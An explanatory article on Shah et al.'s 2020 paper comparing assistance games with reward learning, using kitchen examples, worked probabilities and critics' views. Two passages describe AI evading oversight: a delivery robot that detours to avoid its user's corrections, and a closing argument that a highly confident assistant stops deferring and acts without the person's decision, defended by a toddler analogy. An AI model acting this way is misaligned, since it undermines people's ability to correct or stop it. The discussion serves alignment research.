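# Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning: the kitchen examples of Shah et al. (2020) and what they show

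## How does assistance differ from reward learning?

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, compares two designs for AI systems that have to help a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. In reward learning, one part of the system works out what the person wants and a separate part acts on the answer. In assistance, a single plan covers both tasks. Shah and his co-authors use small examples set in a kitchen to argue that some plainly helpful behaviours come only from assistance. This description is based on the paper's abstract, other authors' descriptions of it, and a long account of the argument that Shah, by then a research scientist at DeepMind, gave on the podcast TalkRL.

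### Learning what to reward

Both designs come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, here by how much the person wants them. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions based on what it has seen so far.

In the textbook setting, a designer writes the reward function by hand. Shah objects that reinforcement learning then treats this function as specifying the best behaviour in every possible circumstance, though no designer has checked them all. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a well-known example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The robot does this without malfunctioning,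 because the designer specified the wrong reward.

The usual remedy is to ask people about particular situations, which is much easier than writing rules for all of them. A person can demonstrate the task, say which of two clips shows better behaviour, or step in with a correction. The system estimates a reward function from this data and then optimises the estimate. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?" and count the separation as a strength. Anyone who understands the learned reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, and engineers can swap in a more capable agent when one becomes available. These are decent engineering reasons for having one module learn the reward and another optimise it, and the case for assistance has to be weighed against them.

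Inverse reinforcement learning is an example of the two-module design. The algorithm infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Shah says that the person typically steers the robot through the whole task by remote control, and the robot does the task alone in a later episode.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toy example that can be worked by hand, in which a person and a robot make office supplies. Let θ (theta) stand for the unknown parameters of the person's true reward function, which here are a single number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. Suppose the robot expects two staples from a person whose θ is below 1/3,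 one of each from a person in the middle third, and two paperclips from anyone higher. If the person makes two staples, the robot then treats all values of θ from 0 to 1/3 as equally likely, with an average of 1/6. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. At θ = 1/6, the 90 staples are worth 75, the mixed batch 50 and the 90 paperclips 15, so the robot makes staples.

The reward learning robot is still unsure of θ when it acts, so uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish assistance from reward learning. Shah points out that the learning module can hand over a whole probability distribution over reward functions. The acting module can then maximise the expected reward, or something more cautious such as the fifth-percentile reward. The difference is that the acting module can't learn any more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in a final phase like this one, the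 robot does best by acting as though the average θ were the true one, so its remaining doubt gives it no reason to ask, wait or watch.

### Assistance as a game

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share one reward function that only the person knows. Its ingredients are:

- S, the states of the world, which both players can see;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person (H for human) and to the assistant (R for robot);
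- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after both have acted;
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ, with a prior that gives each value a probability at the outset;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the shared reward;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

One more piece says how the person behaves. The human model πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) is the probability that a person whose parameters are θ takes action aᴴ in state s. Once the designer has fixed it, only the assistant's policy πᴿ remains to choose. That policy may depend on everything the assistant has seen, but not on θ. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, restate the 2020 paper's definition of a solution, which is the assistant policy with the highest expected total reward:

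E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The expectation runs over the possible values of θ, weighted by the prior, and over everything that might then happen.

This still looks like a game between two parties. With the human model fixed, though, it turns into a problem for one. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the 2020 paper with showing this, and they call the result an assistance POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting step by step when part of the state is hidden. The conversion goes like this:

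1. Make θ part of the state. The full state is now the pair (s, θ). Chance picks θ at the start and it never changes. The assistant sees s and does not see θ.
2. Make the person part of the environment. After the assistant chooses aᴿ, the human model supplies the person's action and T supplies the next state. The chance of reaching s′ is therefore Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over the person's possible actions.
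3. Let the assistant observe the new state and what the person did.
4. Keep R as the reward. Since it depends on the hidden θ, the assistant has to weigh each possible θ by its current probability.

You can also think of an assistance problem as a set of ordinary decision problems in the same world, one for each thing the person might want. The assistant is in one of these problems but can't observe which.

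### What one action reveals

The person's actions are the clue. If b(θ) is the probability that the assistant gives to θ before the person acts, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′) · b(θ′)

where the sum runs over every candidate θ′. A block-building task from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, supplies small numbers. The person wants one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the next can go beside them or on top. For shape A only "beside" is right. For shape B both moves are equally good. A person who never slips, and who picks evenly between equally good moves, plays "beside" with probability 1 when the goal is A and 1/2 when it is B. Say the assistant starts at even odds and the person plays "beside". The probability of A becomes

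(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Real people sometimes make mistakes. The Boltzmann model, a common model of human behavior, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For illustration, suppose β = 1 and "beside" is better than "on top" by one unit under goal A. The chance of "beside" under A drops to about 0.73, and seeing that move now raises the assistant's probability for A only to about 0.59. At β = 0, the person acts at random and the assistant learns nothing from their actions.

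The prior matters as well. If the prior probability of A is 1/4, even the faultless person's move raises it only to 2/5, so the assistant goes on building B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat this as a defect of the human model, which assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that the assistant is watching may choose a move for what it reveals, and an assistant that expects this can infer more from the same move. The quality of the update therefore depends on the human model, which the designer has to supply.

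### Learning as a means

The expected total reward contains no bonus for knowing θ. The assistant benefits from learning about θ only when this leads to better actions later, which is why Shah et al. call such learning instrumental. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and serving the right one earns a reward of 10 while serving the wrong one earns nothing. A guess is then worth 5 on average. If asking a question reduces the reward by 1 and always gets a true answer, asking first is worth 9, so the best policy is to ask. If one goal instead has a probability of 95%, guessing that goal is worth 9.5 and asking is still worth 9, so the best policy is to act without asking. Both behaviors follow from maximizing expected reward, so designers don't have to program the assistant separately to ask in one case and not in the other.

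A separate reward learning module can't calculate whether a question about the reward parameters θ is worth asking, because a different module decides how to act on the answer. It therefore needs an outside rule for when to ask and when to stop. Shah et al. attribute the benefits of assistance to combining learning and acting in a single policy, which lets the robot plan around what it expects to find out later. For example, it can start making a pie before it knows which filling to use.

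A single policy can have separate parts for predicting θ and choosing actions. In Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero, one network output predicts θ and a search procedure picks actions. This still counts as assistance because the search looks ahead through the person's possible actions and uses the prediction of θ that would follow each one. A system with two such parts is a reward learner, in the sense that matters here, when the part that chooses actions plans as if learning were over.

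### Where the model came from

Shah said on TalkRL that the idea came from earlier papers, and that the 2020 paper was meant to explain why he was so keen on their models.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a user picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal. The model includes the user's policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense". Fern and colleagues tested their assistants with people in two game-like environments and in a tool for finding folders on a computer, and report that the assistants cut users' effort substantially.

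The other was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. They started from two flaws in having a robot learn people's reward function by watching them and then adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning may try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. In CIRL the robot always aims to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it, so in CIRL the person is also a player and can choose actions that help the robot learn.

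The office supplies example shows what this adds. Suppose a person has θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples to paperclips. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But suppose a robot will act after her and will interpret her actions as those of an expert working alone. If she makes two staples, it makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own work but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the solution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

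As Shah describes it, the 2020 paper uses the general θ of CIRL but is closer to Fern and colleagues in treating the person as part of the environment, with behaviour that the human model fixes in advance. An assistant can still benefit from a person who teaches, but only if the designer has included the teaching in the human model.

### How a system learns and how it behaves

Reward learning and assistance, as the 2020 paper uses the words, describe what a system does once it is running. Shah distinguishes both from learning from human feedback, which is a way to train a system, so the paper's case for assistance is not an attack on that kind of training. Learning from human feedback includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a chatbot's answers shape its training, and it could in principle produce a system that behaves either way. Shah went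 further in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021, writing that assistance games are best thought of in relation to deployment. It was less clear to him how they applied to training, where no person is in the loop for most of the data.

Laidlaw and colleagues don't keep to this division. They present assistance games as a training method and a rival to RLHF, which they say discourages clarifying questions because it optimises for highly rated single responses. I think the most natural way to reconcile the two views is to treat theirs as a claim about which behaviour a training method tends to produce.

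## What do the kitchen examples show?

"Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" (2020) credits assistance with three behaviours: making plans that depend on answers the assistant doesn't have yet, asking only questions that matter for its plans, and working out what someone wants while helping them. Shah went through an example of each on TalkRL.

### Making the crust before asking about the filling

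A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't ask her while she is at the office. A guess would probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three pies. So the assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to get home, asks which filling she wants and adds it.

An example with made-up numbers, not the paper's, shows how much the order matters. Suppose the three fillings are equally likely and the kitchen has ingredients for only one pie. The right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each step before the pie is ready multiplies its value by 0.95. The crust takes four steps, the filling takes two, and a question takes one. Alice gets home at the end of step 5.

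| Plan | Pie ready after step | Chance of the right pie | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake at once | 6 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then bake | 12 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Make the crust, wait, ask, then fill | 8 | 1 | 0.66 |

Asking guarantees the right pie whether or not the robot has started baking. Making the crust first gets the pie ready four steps sooner, because the robot does that work while Alice is away. If she were at home from the start, this advantage would disappear, because the pie would be ready after step 7 and worth 0.70 whether the robot asked before or after making the crust.

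If the learning phase ends while Alice is still out, the reward learner's acting module receives three equally likely reward functions and can only guess which is right. If the learning phase stays open until she answers, the reward learner can't bake in the meantime. Shah et al. argue that reward learning can't even express the plan that starts with the crust, because that plan includes a question in the middle of the acting phase.

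In an assistance problem, asking Alice is an action just as rolling out dough is, and the policy can make later actions depend on what she answers. The gain comes from swapping the order of two operations. Let b(θ) be the probability that the robot gives to each θ, and let a be the filling. A robot that must fill the pie without hearing from Alice picks the one filling that does best on average:

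maxₐ Σ b(θ) R(a; θ) = 1/3

A robot that will hear a truthful answer first can pick the best filling for each θ, and the average comes afterwards:

Σ b(θ) maxₐ R(a; θ) = 1

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. An assistant can include it in its plans, discounted for the delay, from the first step, while Alice is still at the office. When the crust is ready, at the end of step 4, adding a filling right away is worth 0.30 from that point on, while waiting a step, asking and then adding the filling is worth 0.81. So the robot stands idle for a step even though there is work it could do, and it does this without needing a rule to delay choices that limit its later options.

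The assistant won't always ask, though, because stopping to wait and ask delays the pie by two steps. Guessing becomes the better choice once one filling has a probability above 0.95², or about 90%. The reward learner has to ask before it starts baking, which delays the pie by six steps, so guessing is better above about 74%. If the probability of apple is 80%, the reward learner should guess and the assistant should still ask. Being able to bake first shortens the delay from asking, so more questions are worth asking.

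The plan also works if Alice may not come. Suppose she has only a one in ten chance of being home after step 5, and otherwise won't be back in time to help. A robot that makes the crust, waits one step for her and guesses if she doesn't appear gets about 0.28 on average, slightly better than guessing at once.

A reward learner can go wrong even if it keeps updating its estimate while it works. An article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example. A robot is delivering an item from a store, and it assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40% to the office. At every moment it acts on the reward function that best explains what it has seen so far, which currently rewards delivery to the home. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch, and a user who sees the robot going the wrong way can correct it.

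Under the robot's current reward function, a correction could only send the item to the wrong place, so passing the restaurant scores 0.6 and avoiding it scores 1. The robot will therefore accept a long detour to stay out of sight. The same probabilities give the opposite result when scored by what the user actually wants, with 1 for passing and 0.6 for avoiding. A robot that ignores the possibility that its estimate will change has no reason to make this detour, but it also has no reason to look for the user.

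One remedy in the article is to define the robot's goal permanently as the user's reward, judged using everything the robot will ever observe. Assistance already does this, because θ is a hidden fact that stays the same while the robot's beliefs about it change. But the article also suggests that the robot could learn that people don't want it to dodge their corrections, just as it learns their other preferences, because they would say so if asked. The delivery example is therefore a good argument against one simple way of combining learning with acting, but a weaker argument against all alternatives to assistance.

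### Questions about dinner and questions about Martians

Reward learners can ask questions too. In active reward learning, the robot chooses what to ask instead of taking whatever data people provide. Shah imagines a household robot of this kind on its first day. It asks a reasonable question about what time you like to have dinner. Some questions later, it asks what colour you would paint your house, and then where you would want to hide if aliens came from Mars.

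All of these questions are about θ, since a complete reward function covers hiding from Martians. A human helper wouldn't ask the last one, because the situation will almost certainly never come up. To know that, the robot needs to predict what it is likely to do and where that will lead, and a separate learning module doesn't have that prediction.

An assistant has that forecast and can weigh each question against it. Roughly,

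value of asking = (chance that the answer changes the plan) × (average gain when it does) − (cost of asking)

In the pie example, the crust is ready and Alice has just come home. Without asking her, the robot would guess the filling, so her answer has a 2/3 chance of changing it. When the filling changes, a pie worth 0.90 replaces a worthless one. The question also delays the pie by a step, which lowers the value by about 0.05, so asking is worth about 0.56.

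Suppose each interruption by the household robot lowers the reward by 0.1 (these numbers are also made up). If there is a 60% chance that your answer changes what time the robot serves dinner, and that change adds 5, asking has an expected net gain of 2.9. For the Martians, suppose the chance of a landing is one in a million, your answer has an even chance of changing the hiding place, and a better hiding place adds 1,000 if they land. The expected gain from your answer is then 0.0005, which is less than the 0.1 lost by interrupting you, so the robot should not ask.

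A researcher's blog post, *Alignment between human and agent* (2025), gives the exact form of the gain, before subtracting the cost of asking. Its name is the expected value of information, or EVOI. For a question q with possible answers x,

EVOI(q) = Σₓ P(x) · V*(bₓ) − V*(b)

Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, bₓ is its belief after hearing x, and V* is the expected reward of the best plan under a given belief. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, EVOI is zero, even if the robot learns a lot from the answer.

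The post has a small example in which two questions reduce uncertainty equally, but only one helps a robot choose between two plans. Three reward functions are equally likely. The first plan is worth 1, 0 and 0.5 under the three functions, and the second is worth 0, 1 and 0.5. The robot can ask whether the first function is the true one or whether the third is. Either question removes about 0.92 of the robot's 1.58 bits of entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. Asking about the first function raises the expected reward by 1/3, because the robot takes the first plan after a yes and the second after a no. Asking about the third doesn't raise it at all, because the two plans have the same expected reward whichever answer the robot gets.

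The robot uses the acting module to compute V*. To score a single question, it must find the best plan for every possible answer, which according to the post quickly takes a lot of computation. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), a paper about assistants that advise people on their decisions, cites Shah et al. for the point that an assistant that learns and acts at the same time can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

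EVOI for a single question still leaves out timing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever paint the house. Your answer has an even chance of changing the colour, and the right colour is worth 5 more than the wrong one. The expected gain from asking is 0.25, or 0.15 after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption, so by this formula the robot should ask today. But if it waits and asks only if the painting goes ahead, it gets the same expected gain and interrupts you only one time in ten, for a net value of 0.24. Shah makes the same point about the Martians. The robot can leave Alice alone until it learns that a landing is likely, and ask then. An assistance policy accounts for this because asking later is one of the plans it compares.

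The Martian example is somewhat exaggerated. An engineer could rule out Martians by limiting a reward learner's questions to a list of household topics. But the engineer would then have to predict which topics will matter, and do so again for the next house.

How people interpret a robot's questions also matters. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey observe in *Here's What I've Learned* that robots tend to choose the questions that tell them most about a person's preferences, and that people watching may find these questions arbitrary and misleading. An assistant would skip some of these questions because the answers wouldn't affect its plans. But a relevant question could still puzzle people who don't know what the assistant has already worked out. The assistant would account for this only if its reward or its human model included how its questions affect people.

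### Helping with a pie that someone has started

In the last example, the robot asks no questions. It starts with an obviously useful task, putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile, the person begins to collect the ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

A reward learner, as Shah describes it, would have to watch someone make an entire cake from scratch and could help only the next time. Someone who bakes the same cake every week would go without help only once. The delay matters much more for tasks that people do once, or do differently each time, because the learner is ready to help only after the job is over.

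The human model makes the difference here because it lets the robot use each of the person's actions as evidence on its next step. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Alice is equally likely to be making a pie, a soup or a salad. Fetching the bowl is worth 1 if she is making a pie and −1 otherwise, since it gets in her way and someone has to put it back. Loading the dishwasher is worth 0.5 whatever she is making, so, like making the pie crust, it is worth doing under every θ. At this point fetching the bowl has an expected value of −0.33, so the robot loads the dishwasher.

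Then Alice takes out the flour. Suppose the human model gives this a probability of 0.8 if she wants a pie, 0.2 if she wants a soup (she might use flour to thicken it), and 0 if she wants a salad. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants a pie rises from 1/3 to 0.8. Fetching the bowl is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than the dishes are worth, so the robot switches to that.

Because Alice will get the sugar anyway, the robot adds more to their shared reward by getting the bowl. A robot that did whatever it expected her to do next would reach for the sugar too. Laidlaw and colleagues say that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, as the robot's do here, instead of merely predicting or replacing them.

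The robot's behaviour is sensitive to the designer's assumptions. If the probability of flour for a soup is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same observation raises the probability of a pie only to about 0.62. The bowl is then worth 0.23, and the robot carries on with the dishes. Shah himself says that the assistant can help within the episode if it knows enough about how the world works, and about what θ is likely to be, for its guesses to be safe to act on.

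### Optimal agents in simple environments

Robin Chauhan, the host of TalkRL, remarked that the robot with all the irrelevant questions sounded like a four-year-old, and that assistance seemed to call for something more mature. Shah agreed, and explained that the whole paper assumes agents that are optimal for the mathematics it sets out. He and his co-authors set aside how to build such agents and ask whether people would want their behaviour.

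The kitchen examples illustrate what optimal agents do in simple environments. Alice is part of the model, not a human participant, and she answers when the robot asks her. The pie example also favors assistance, because the person is away and all the options share a first stage. It can show that such situations exist, but not how common they are in real kitchens or how much time an assistant would save there.

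This is still useful evidence, because if the optimal agent had behaved badly, better algorithms would only have brought real systems closer to that behaviour. For example, the more accurately the delivery robot predicts its own future, the harder it works to avoid its user.

Russell (2020) makes the broader claim, in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, that assistance POMDPs and a related framework allow certain desirable behaviours to emerge as solutions, so designers don't have to program them in. Russell co-authored Shah et al. (2020) and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The pie example supports his claim fairly well.

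The designers must supply everything the calculation starts from, including the list of possible fillings. If peach is not on that list and Alice comes home and asks for it, the robot's model gives her answer a probability of zero under every θ. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the update is undefined.

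## Do the examples prove that reward learning cannot do this, and what have critics said?

Shah claims that a reward learner cannot express the plan for the pie, which is stronger than saying it would usually find a worse plan. Whether Shah is right depends on what counts as reward learning.

### Assistance in two phases

Shah and his co-authors define both designs formally and show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, in which the robot and the person finish communicating before the robot acts. On TalkRL, Shah described the first phase as any interaction that leaves the system with a guess about the reward function. In the second phase, the system acts on that guess without asking anything more. The office supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the same two phases.

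A short sketch (not the paper's own proof) shows why the restriction has this effect. Let V(s, b) be the most reward an assistant can expect in total, starting from state s with belief b about θ. Write r(s, a; θ) for the reward it expects from action a if θ is the truth. Then

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(θ) r(s, a; θ) + γ Σₒ P(o | s, a, b) · V(sₒ, bₒ) ]

Here o is the assistant's next observation, including what the person does, sₒ is the new state, and bₒ is the belief after a Bayesian update on o.

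In the communication phase, questions and answers change b but not the kitchen, which is what a learning module does. In the action phase, the person does nothing informative, so bₒ equals b at every step and the formula reduces to what an acting module does, ordinary planning for a fixed average reward. Only b passes from one phase to the other.

An optimal assistant never does worse than a reward learner in the same kitchen, since it could choose to behave like one. It does better when useful information can arrive, or becomes easier to obtain, after the work has started. The crust plan and the mixing bowl both depend on this, so it is accurate to say that reward learning cannot do what the assistant does in those two examples.

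It is less accurate for the question about Martians. A learning module could score its questions by their expected value of information if someone gave it a forecast of the action phase. The best two-phase system does this, so it would not ask about Martians. However, it can't postpone the question until a landing looks likely.

### Taking turns between learning and acting

In active reward learning, the system picks its own questions but finishes asking them before it acts. A natural fix is to let it go back and ask more, which Shah and his co-authors call interactive reward learning. The system might, for example, learn for ten steps, act for ten, then learn for ten more, with the learning and acting modules still separate. Shah said that they mostly made the category up because people kept suggesting that it might work and the authors wanted to show that it doesn't.

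A variation on the pie example shows what goes wrong. It uses the same invented numbers as before: the filling takes two steps, a question takes one, Alice gets home at the end of step 5, and each step before the pie is ready multiplies its value by 0.95. The robot now has a choice of crusts. A plain crust takes five steps and suits all three fillings. A faster crust takes four steps but suits only one filling, which the robot has to choose in advance. The robot is scheduled to act for four steps, learn for two, and then act again.

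The acting module plans as if it will get no more information, so it settles on one filling, say apple. Its plan with the fast crust finishes after six steps and has an average value of 0.25, while its plan with the plain crust finishes after seven and has an average value of 0.23, so it makes the fast crust. Then Alice comes home, the learning module asks her what she wants, and two times out of three the crust is useless. The pie is ready after step 8 and is worth 0.22 on average. An assistant makes the plain crust, asks Alice in step 6, and has the right pie ready, also after step 8, for a value of 0.66.

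The alternating robot asked the right question at a good time, but it had already made a mistake by choosing a crust as though its belief would never change. In the formula, its acting module uses b where an assistant uses bₒ.

If there had been only one kind of crust, this schedule would have worked, because the learning phase happens to begin just as the crust is done. If the robot had acted for one more step before learning, it would have been halfway through making a filling it had guessed. A designer could tune the schedule to the recipe, but then the designer would be planning around Alice's answer instead of the robot.

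### Is the result true by definition?

A sceptic can reply that the acting module could be built better. If designers tell it when the next learning phase is due and what Alice might say, and let it plan for each answer, it will choose the plain crust. But under the definitions in the 2020 paper, that system is an assistant, even if its code still has two modules. Any reward learner that solves the pie example would likewise be reclassified as an assistant, so no counterexample is possible.

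This is logically correct, so the kitchen examples can't show that engineers who start from reward learning are stuck with its limits, because they can add what it lacks.

The defence of the definitions is that they describe how people build these systems, including inverse reinforcement learning and the reward modelling that Leike and colleagues proposed. The paper also identifies the missing piece, which isn't obvious in advance. People who proposed alternating phases evidently thought the problem was learning too early or too rarely. But the delivery robot in the Arbital example updates its estimate at every moment and still goes wrong, because it doesn't plan on being corrected.

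So the claim that reward learning "cannot" do this holds for a planner that treats its current belief as final. We would have to examine a given product to know whether it contains such a planner, because the definitions don't determine this.

### The cost of an optimal assistant

The guarantee that assistance never does worse than reward learning applies to optimal assistants. An assistant that plans badly can easily do worse than a reward learner that plans well, and planning well is much harder for the assistant.

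Shah explained on the podcast that optimal assistance is difficult because the assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have, and update all of them as it watches her. Twenty independent yes-or-no preferences give more than a million candidates for θ, and thirty give more than a billion. The assistant also has to plan for the different beliefs it might hold later, depending on Alice's answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game reduces to a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two agents with private information, but they add that POMDPs are "difficult in their own right".

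Until recently, this kept the experiments small. Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier assistance games as set in small two-dimensional grids, with around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for a repeated version of the game. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. A strategy for the pair says what she does for each preference and what the assistant does after each of her actions. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ strategies, about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching this list and earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best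 fixed strategy would have earned, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero as play continues. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

This limit doesn't carry over directly to the 2020 paper. In the repeated game, the person's strategy isn't fixed either, and the hard part is finding a good code for her and the assistant to share. If a human model fixes her strategy, a single round becomes easy, because the assistant can work out the likely preferences behind each of her actions and pick the best response. The kitchen examples do use a fixed human model, and they are hard because the assistant has to plan many steps ahead.

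### When the model of the person is wrong

The kitchen examples also assume that the human model is correct and that the true θ is on the assistant's list. An experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives some idea of how much the first assumption matters. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. The researchers varied how reliable the robot expected the person's choices to be. The robot lost least when it expected behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

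Russell wrote in a 2020 report on his centre's work that some misspecification is "somewhat inevitable" when a system learns preferences from people's physical behaviour. Shah accepts that every model will be wrong somewhere, but wants to know exactly how a system would misbehave before he worries.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot allows for only two kinds of people, those who want a sweet pie on 60% of evenings and those who want one on 90%. Alice wants one on half of evenings, so neither description fits her. The robot starts by treating the two as equally likely, then watches her for twenty evenings, and she wants a sweet pie on ten of them. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 60% are now about 18,000 to 1. The robot is almost certain of a false description and has little reason to keep asking.

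Another mistake is to assume that people already know what they like. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the 2020 paper, had studied this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). At each step a person suggests one of several options, the robot picks that option or another, and the person finds out how good the pick was. If she knows the options and nearly always suggests the best, the robot does well by picking the one she has suggested most often. Looking back in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan considers the main result to be that a robot that ignores the fact that she is still learning can do badly however long the interaction lasts, because it may keep her from finding out what she likes. For example, if Alice has only tasted apple pie but would prefer cherry, she suggests apple, the robot takes this as her considered view, and she never tastes cherry.

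Chan criticizes the paper because its setting may be too simple to be interesting, it has no data from real people, and modelling human learning explicitly is difficult in practice. But he still thinks it is right that inferring preferences requires a model of how people fall short of ideal choices, which is its core idea. The same applies to preferences that change. Shah himself calls the fixed reward function the most glaring fault in a plan to run an optimal assistance-game strategy literally.

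Reward learners have these problems too, since they also use a model of the human to interpret demonstrations and answers. But a designer can inspect their learned reward function before anything acts on it, whereas there is no time for inspection when an assistant reaches for the mixing bowl seconds after Alice takes out the flour.

### How people received the paper

The paper won one of four Best Paper Awards at a workshop on cooperative AI, according to the organisers' *Workshop papers* page. The workshop used double-blind review, and accepted papers were non-archival, so authors could still submit them elsewhere. Cooperative AI's *NeurIPS 2020* programme lists a spotlight talk on the paper for 12 December 2020.

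Chauhan, the TalkRL host, called the paper "absolutely fascinating" and "mind blowing", and urged listeners to read it. He had been puzzled by the line about the equivalence with two-phase assistance. In the same interview, Shah said he still agreed with the paper's point and expected to keep pushing for it at DeepMind, but had no plans for more research on the mathematics. He thought he had said what he wanted to say, and that finding algorithms to optimise it directly would be a less valuable use of his time.

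Later work on assistance games cites the paper as settled background. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, credit it with showing that an assistant could satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. That summary is fair when the agents are optimal and their models are correct.

A reading group at Cambridge's engineering department held a talk called *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*. According to its abstract, the talk would compare assistance with reward learning and discuss the flaws of assistance for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Like most of the published criticism, the abstract is about assistance games in general and doesn't mention the 2020 paper.

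### The dispute over assistance games

Shah has raised one of the main doubts about the wider research programme. He has argued in online discussions that deep learning amounts to a search over programs for one that scores well in training. The intelligent part is the program the search finds, which the designers don't write. If they want a system that stays uncertain about people's wishes and learns by watching them, that program has to reason that way. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs would do the same on those inputs, only some of which reason like assistants. Shah would be much keener on assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

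This does not refute the kitchen argument. Shah divides the problem into what an AI system should do and how to make it do that, and he regards assistance games as an answer to the first question only. He considers the second question more pressing, and deep learning is a possible answer to it.

Other critics think that assistance games contribute little even to the first question. One wrote that 99% of the problem lies in the rule for updating beliefs about what people value, and that the formalism puts this rule in a small box (here πᴴ, the human model) which researchers then ignore. Shah replied that someone who wants to reach the Moon should be excited to discover the rocket equation, even though nearly all the work of building a rocket is still ahead. Another participant answered that the rocket equation accounts for well over 5% of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon, while assistance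 games account for less than 5% of that work for alignment, and probably less than 1%. Neither side offered a way to measure these percentages. A reward learner needs the same updating rule, so the criticism gives no reason to prefer reward learning.

A further objection is that an assistant has less reason to defer to people as it becomes more confident about θ. People had hoped that its uncertainty would lead it to let them correct it or switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 10 to Alice if it has understood her and −10 if it hasn't. At 60% confidence, going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting her decide is worth 6, because she would stop the action if the robot had misunderstood her. The benefit of letting her decide shrinks to 0.1 at 99% confidence, where the two values are 9.8 and 9.9, and to zero at full confidence. At 99%, the robot would therefore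 go ahead without her if waiting for her decision reduced the value by 0.2.

Shah doesn't find this troubling in itself. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, parents who care about the toddler don't grant the wish. He thinks people fear a machine with a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, whereas an assistant would work hard to get it right. A very powerful assistant with billions of years ahead of it should be willing to spend a thousand of them on a single bit of information about θ, if that bit had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result.

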